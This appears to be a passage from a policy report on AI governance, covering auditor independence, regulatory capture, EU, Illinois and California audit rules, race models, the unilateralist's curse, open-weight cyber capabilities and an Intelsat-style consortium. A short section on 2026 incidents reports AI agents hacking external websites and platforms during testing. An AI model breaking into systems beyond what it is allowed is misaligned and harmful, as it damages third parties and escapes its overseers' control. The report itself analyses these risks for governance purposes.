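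Auditors are easier to check when there are only a few large developers. Suppose an auditor expects to gain $2 million in future business by passing a careless developer. If a second team checks one audit in five and always detects a false report, the penalty for lying must exceed $10 million to deter the auditor, and a small firm may not have that much to lose. With so few developers, a regulator could afford to have every audit checked, and a penalty just above $2 million would be enough.

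Accurate audits also need a regulator that acts on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of nearly one plant in ten, so a polluter could lose its electricity after an honest report. An AI developer that faces only a small fine may not change its behavior.

### How companies influence their regulators

Regulatory capture can happen even when taxpayers fund a regulator entirely. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 mechanisms of capture in AI, including lobbying, private meetings, jobs for former officials, funding of academic research, exaggerated claims about technology, and disregard of existing laws. The list is based on a review of earlier work on industries such as tobacco and oil, and on ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news reports.

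They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had gathered. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately, then resolved their differences by discussion.

They recorded 249 instances and found at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of avoiding the law, such as disputed interpretations of copyright or privacy rules. In 49 articles, they found arguments that served to justify such conduct. The most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. They counted ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry.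 In four, an official held a stake in a company while in public office.

The 89 articles with some form of capture don't show what share of AI regulation companies have captured, because the frequencies depend heavily on how researchers choose their articles. The researchers' own collection consisted of articles about regulation and attempts to influence it, and lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Capture was also hard to recognise consistently. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

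Some of the labels are also very broad. A company can break copyright law without having captured the body that enforces it, and an official who says a rule would slow innovation may be right. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. They also call for wider sampling, since one news agency supplied most of the articles.

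The catalogue is more useful as a checklist of weaknesses when designing an overseer. Rules about appointment and pay would stop an official from owning shares in a provider, but not from learning everything about AI from its staff. If several overseers did so, they would share a source of information, like the three bodies that read the same report. Independent research helps only if its funding is also independent. The lab that led the study receives grants from several philanthropic foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate. This avoids reliance on AI companies, but it would create a shared dependence if the same foundations funded most independent watchdogs.

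Birhane and colleagues also warn that governments depend heavily on large technology companies' infrastructure. An agency analysing a provider's safety records would be in a weak position if it used that provider's model to do so. It would do better to run an open-weight model itself.

### What the law provides so far

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

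The Commission is the main holder of these powers, and it also wants Europe to adopt AI quickly. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to serious risks, but only the Commission can act on the alert. Birhane and colleagues complain that the EU's code of practice for these models was weakened over successive drafts until its protections for human rights were optional. If they are right, the Commission's strong formal powers did not prevent industry from influencing the standards it applies.

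Illinois took a different approach in July 2026, when it passed what Latham & Watkins describes as the first American law to require audits of large AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law, including the safety framework it wrote for itself.

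Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read them on the premises or take no notes. The developer also chooses the auditor, pays it and can decline to hire it again, as plants could under Gujarat's old system. The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a copy with the redactions it considers necessary. The state's emergency-management agency and attorney general are entitled only to a redacted version, so the developer has some control over what they learn.

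The law gives officials other sources of information. Every three months, large developers must normally send the agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal some of the exclusive access that worries researchers who study AI-enabled coups. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers, which matters because they may know what management kept from the auditor.

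SB 813, one of two laws on AI auditors that California signed in September 2026, concerns "independent verification organisations", bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for recognising these bodies and procedures for removing them. A recognised body may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit. Its main incentive is that a court can treat a past audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence if an AI system causes harm.

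SB 813 also requires working groups on the standards to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Birhane and colleagues count companies' involvement in rule-making as capture only when it has no legal mandate, so they would not count this arrangement. It could still let companies steer the standards, although rivals may catch one another's attempts.

The other Californian law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and may not retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry.

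| | EU AI Act | Illinois audit law | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer | The Commission | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit; the state recognises qualified bodies |
| Who pays | The public | The developer | The developer |
| Access | Documents, the model and its source code, on request | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | As the developer and auditor agree |
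| Who publishes | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The developer, with redactions | The auditor reports on its methods and funding, not on each audit |
| Power to halt | The Commission can seek withdrawal, backed by fines | None for the auditor | None |
| Start | Enforcement since August 2026 | Audits from January 2028 | State criteria due by January 2028 |

The penalties differ greatly too. A provider with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million. Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher cap is at most 0.6% of revenue for any developer covered by the audit requirement.

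On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name somebody to oversee it. No court can enforce the accord. An overseer who owes the job to the president might find it hard to defend a company the president disliked, or to restrain one that was helping him misuse AI.

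Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess its work from inside. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff could see problems that an annual audit would miss, including those with unreleased models. They could also come to share the staff's point of view, or hesitate to criticise people they see every day. Because no law backs the promise, a company could limit what evaluators see, forbid them to publish or remove them.

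Illinois could make its audits more independent by amending its existing law. Latham & Watkins note that the state will already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. The legislature could add the auditors' pay to those fees and let the state assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It could also require auditors to send their full reports directly to the attorney general, who could then judge the developer's redactions. A second team could repeat part of each audit. These changes would make audits more expensive and wouldn't create more qualified auditors, but audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves some time to train more.

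## Would more providers make AI more dangerous?

More developers would make the shortage of auditors worse. Inspectors can get to know five companies well, but probably not fifty. Buying from several suppliers and running models in-house protect customers by giving them alternatives. But if these remedies also give more people access to dangerous AI, they would make customers more independent while increasing the risk to everyone else.

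Having few developers makes AI easier to inspect, secure and slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes aiming regulation of the most advanced AI at large developers instead of at particular models or uses, which is practical while there are few such developers. A thief can copy a model's parameters like any other file, so every company that holds a dangerous model is another site to guard. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could keep records of large AI projects, check what customers are doing and act against those that break the rules. This would make it easier for regulators to enforce the law, but it would also give cloud companies more reasons to watch their customers and cut them off, so those decisions would need outside review.

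### When more teams take less care

Slowing down is difficult because a developer that pauses may lose to one that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

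Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

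s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier. If μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

The result changes with what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 0.5.

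| What each team knows | Skill matters little (μ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 5): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams reduce the risk only when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Today's AI developers are probably closer to the bottom row, because public tests show roughly how good everyone's models are. In that row, five teams are more dangerous than two whether skill matters or not.

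The model assumes that the race ends when one team wins, but the lead in AI has so far passed repeatedly from one developer to another. A decisive win would become more likely if AI took over AI research. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They also recommend reducing enmity between teams through trust, shared technology and common aims, which would make the race safer without reducing the number of teams.

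*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave as race models predict. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The experiment was a game without the lawyers, regulators or safety staff who might restrain a real company, but it suggests that a trailing developer could be more dangerous than a leading one.

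### Fewer developers or a common rule?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that can be used to compare reducing the number of developers with making them all follow the same rule. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them.

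| Situation | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race, but arriving first matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three follow the rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

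The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons are informative. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for all three lowers it by 69 points. A rule that delayed AI by at most a year would still lower the risk to 47%, slightly less than with two developers. If only one developer slowed down, the benefit would be much smaller.

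These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. Gan also tried giving each developer a fixed danger of its own. Developers may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rose with each developer added, from one to five. The White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race in this model, because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

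Releasing a model first matters less if customers can easily switch to a later one. Portability rules might therefore make the race slower and safer without reducing the number of developers. Gan didn't test such rules, and they could have the opposite effect if developers rushed out new versions to keep their customers.

### One mistaken developer is enough

Some dangers arise even without a race. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the best for everyone but disagree about whether some action would be harmful. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. Its example is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants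 destroyed large areas of farmland.

The argument assumes that each actor can go ahead without the others, and that their errors of judgement are independent. If each of N actors has a probability p of misjudging a harmful release as safe, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 5%, the probability is 5% for one actor and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% for ten, even if none of them is greedy or unusually careless.

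N should include only actors able to do the particular harm. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries. If each had a 5% chance of making the mistake, at least one would almost certainly make it, but most of those programmes have probably never had a model capable of serious harm. Companies that only host someone else's closed model don't add to N either, unless they can copy it or remove its safeguards.

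Adding developers increases the danger less if they share the same weaknesses. If ten developers all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful release would stay closer to 5%. Shared weaknesses would, however, make backup providers less reliable for a hospital. Using different tests is still useful, because a single developer with a better test could warn the others.

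A group can escape the curse by deciding together. If ten developers voted and all obeyed the majority, a harmful release would happen only if at least six of them misjudged it, which has a probability of about three in a million. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists did something similar when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. They didn't have to merge their laboratories to coordinate, but they had much less money at stake than AI developers have.

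Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, as it does with overseers, because one mistaken developer could then block a beneficial release. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

Acting alone has also done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the original paper's admission that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably opposed leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier societies were often too deferential. Both sides could accept different rules for different acts. A whistleblower at an AI company gives the public information to judge for itself, while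 a developer that publishes a dangerous model makes an irreversible decision for everyone.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest way to increase the number of capable actors. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long advanced hacking abilities take to spread this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones. The stronger, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

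Cost was not a major obstacle. A long attempt at one simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, and AISI estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. Once people download such a model, its developer also can't monitor how they use it or ban their accounts.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so matching an older model there doesn't prove that an open-weight model could break into a well-protected company. At the time of the tests, open-weight developers also hadn't caught up with the large improvements in closed models of April 2026, and AISI doesn't assume that they will catch up as quickly as they did before. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

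The gap gives defenders some months to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use similar abilities without supervision. For this danger, the number of providers matters less than whether they publish their weights. Ten companies that keep their models closed and supervised give fewer people unsupervised access than one company that publishes its weights. But open weights also give users independence, and AISI notes that they make some safety research possible. AISI's tests measure ability, so we can't use them to determine whether open-weight models have caused more harm than they have prevented.

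### What the 2026 incidents add

AI agents with unpublished weights have also reached external systems. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* reports that models hacked several websites and platforms during testing. It names OpenAI's agents in two 2026 cases, one at Hugging Face and one at an Australian government health website.

OpenAI is one of the largest and richest AI developers, so limiting AI development to a few big companies would not have prevented these incidents. It also would not guarantee prompt disclosure. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says OpenAI was slow to disclose its breaches and notify those affected. The incidents also show that customer choice offers limited protection, because an organisation can be attacked by an AI whose developer it has never dealt with.

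They don't show how the danger changes with the number of developers. Each company that tests such agents adds another chance of an accident, as in the formula for the unilateralist's curse. To estimate that chance, we would need to know how many tests each developer ran and how many ended without incident. A small newcomer might take less care than OpenAI, or its agents might be too weak to break into anything.

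The Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed responded by proposing a federal agency that could inspect AI laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Such an agency could supervise a few developers more easily than many, but it could exist without giving those few developers control over their customers.

### Few producers, shared control

Most towns have one electricity network, because building several would be wasteful. The company that runs it still can't refuse to serve a household because it dislikes them. Production and control can be separated in the same way for AI. A few heavily guarded facilities could build the most capable models, while public rules set who may use them and on what terms.

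*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) proposes a duty of non-discrimination for general-purpose models, because anyone denied access to them could be at a great economic disadvantage. American electricity law forbids undue preference and unreasonable differences in price or service between customers. A similar rule could stop a model developer that runs an app store from favouring its own apps.

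For the hospital, such a law would need four parts:

1. The provider publishes its prices and its grounds for refusing service.
2. It offers the same terms to all hospitals that need a similar service.
3. If it wants to suspend the hospital, it gives its reasons and normally some notice.
4. A regulator can quickly restore the service and award compensation.

This would supply the reasons, review and consequences that accountable control requires, even if the hospital could not switch to another provider. It would also be less risky than distributing copies of the model, because the provider could still watch for misuse and cut off an attacker's access.

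The rule is harder to write for AI than for electricity. Kilowatt-hours are all the same, but an AI provider can treat all hospitals equally and still make its model worse for all of them, so the law would also need to cover how models are changed and retired. Some models are too dangerous to sell to everybody, as Anthropic decided with Mythos 5, so regulators would have to distinguish fair safety limits from excuses for excluding a rival. A strict duty to serve could also have obliged Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause. If a legislature took away a provider's right to refuse, it would have to set limits on surveillance and weapons itself.

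Utility rules can also leave a company in control of several layers of supply. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) found several of these layers highly concentrated. US Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to bar companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. Her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would also put union and public-interest representatives on companies' boards and require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

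Under the same framework, a company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. This would make AI companies more answerable to elected politicians, but it would also give a hostile majority a way to close a company that had criticised it. The dispute over Claude suggests that a charter system should require evidence for refusing a charter and let the company operate during an appeal, unless the danger is urgent.

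### What Intelsat did

Countries could share control of one producer through a consortium, as they did with Intelsat for communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the best technology and could have built a system alone, but it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The members paid for the satellites, shared the returns and had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. COMSAT, a private company established by the US government, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

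Votes depended on how much each country used the system. The first agreement was temporary, and its replacement took effect in 1973.

| | 1964 agreement | 1973 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

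The United States could block any decision under the 1964 agreement, but it couldn't make the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed its votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the share needed from other members fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets and launches, so Europe could delay these but not stop them if the other three countries sided with the Americans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

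Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its rules against price discrimination helped poorer countries, because when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them elsewhere too.

Intelsat was less successful at sharing power widely and at lasting. The founders left developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because the United States expected them to demand one vote per country. Armed forces built their own classified satellites. The Soviet Union launched a small rival system in 1971, and Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and then to undersea cables. Rich countries lost interest in supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

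### Could a consortium control advanced AI?

Some researchers want a similar body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving one international project a monopoly on developing AGI while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A monopoly would end the race between developers, and no other developer could make a unilateral mistake. It would also leave dissatisfied members without an alternative, so their protection would depend on the voting rules and whether anyone followed them.

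Voting rights offer weak protection if one member hosts all the data centres. Suppose an AI consortium had used Intelsat's 1964 rules in June 2026, with its data centres in the United States and an American company as manager. Its members could have voted against suspending foreign users, but the US Commerce Department would still have ordered the manager to do so, with penalties for ignoring the order. Putting data centres in several countries would make it harder for one government to cut off foreign users. But if each country held a complete working copy of the model, each could also misuse it or have it stolen. The consortium could reduce that risk by dividing the parts needed to run the model among several countries, although any one of them might then be able to stop the service.

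Members can also gain influence by controlling something the host needs. Intelsat's satellites, for example, needed ground stations in other countries. The United States depends on its allies more for advanced AI than it did for Intelsat, because it needs chips made in Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. In Emerson's terms, that mutual dependence could give the allies more power than their votes would.

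Forethought acknowledges that governments would be less willing to share AGI than communications satellites because AGI would have more important military uses, and it leaves open whether an international project is desirable. Intelsat's history gives another reason for doubt, since several countries eventually built rival satellites. If a consortium failed to prevent rival AI projects, it would add one more competitor to the race.

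Developers could also share safety work without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Joint research would be easier to arrange than a consortium and would keep several suppliers in the market, but it wouldn't stop any of them from speeding up.

### Which remedies add dangerous actors?

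The answer differs from one remedy to the next, and often depends on how capable the model is.

| Remedy | Does it increase the number of actors able to cause serious harm? | What customers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a second existing provider | No | A working alternative |
| Portability and exit rights | No | Cheaper and faster switching |
| More hosts for a model already published | Hardly, since anyone can download it | More choice of host |
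| Running a published model in-house | Hardly, for the same reason | Protection from being cut off |
| Publishing a more capable model's weights | Yes, permanently, if it has dangerous abilities | A model that nobody can withdraw |
| Funding a new developer, public or private | Yes, if it reaches the frontier | A new supplier |
| Utility rules | No, if providers may still refuse dangerous users | Fair terms without having to leave |
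| International consortium | Fewer if it replaces rival developers, one more if it joins them | A vote for member states, and few alternatives |

The hospital's own plan adds almost nothing to the danger, because signing a second contract, keeping records portable and storing a copy of a published model don't give anyone a new ability to attack others. A regulator worried about dangerous AI has little reason to oppose any of these steps.

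Reducing dependence conflicts with safety mainly when it involves new models at the frontier. A government that pays for another frontier developer, or encourages one to publish its weights, may make many countries less dependent, but it also increases the number of people who could make an irreversible mistake. Apertus is far enough behind the leading models that this risk is probably small. The case for waiting to release a model is much stronger if it has hacking abilities like those of Mythos 5, because defenders need time to repair the weaknesses it can find.
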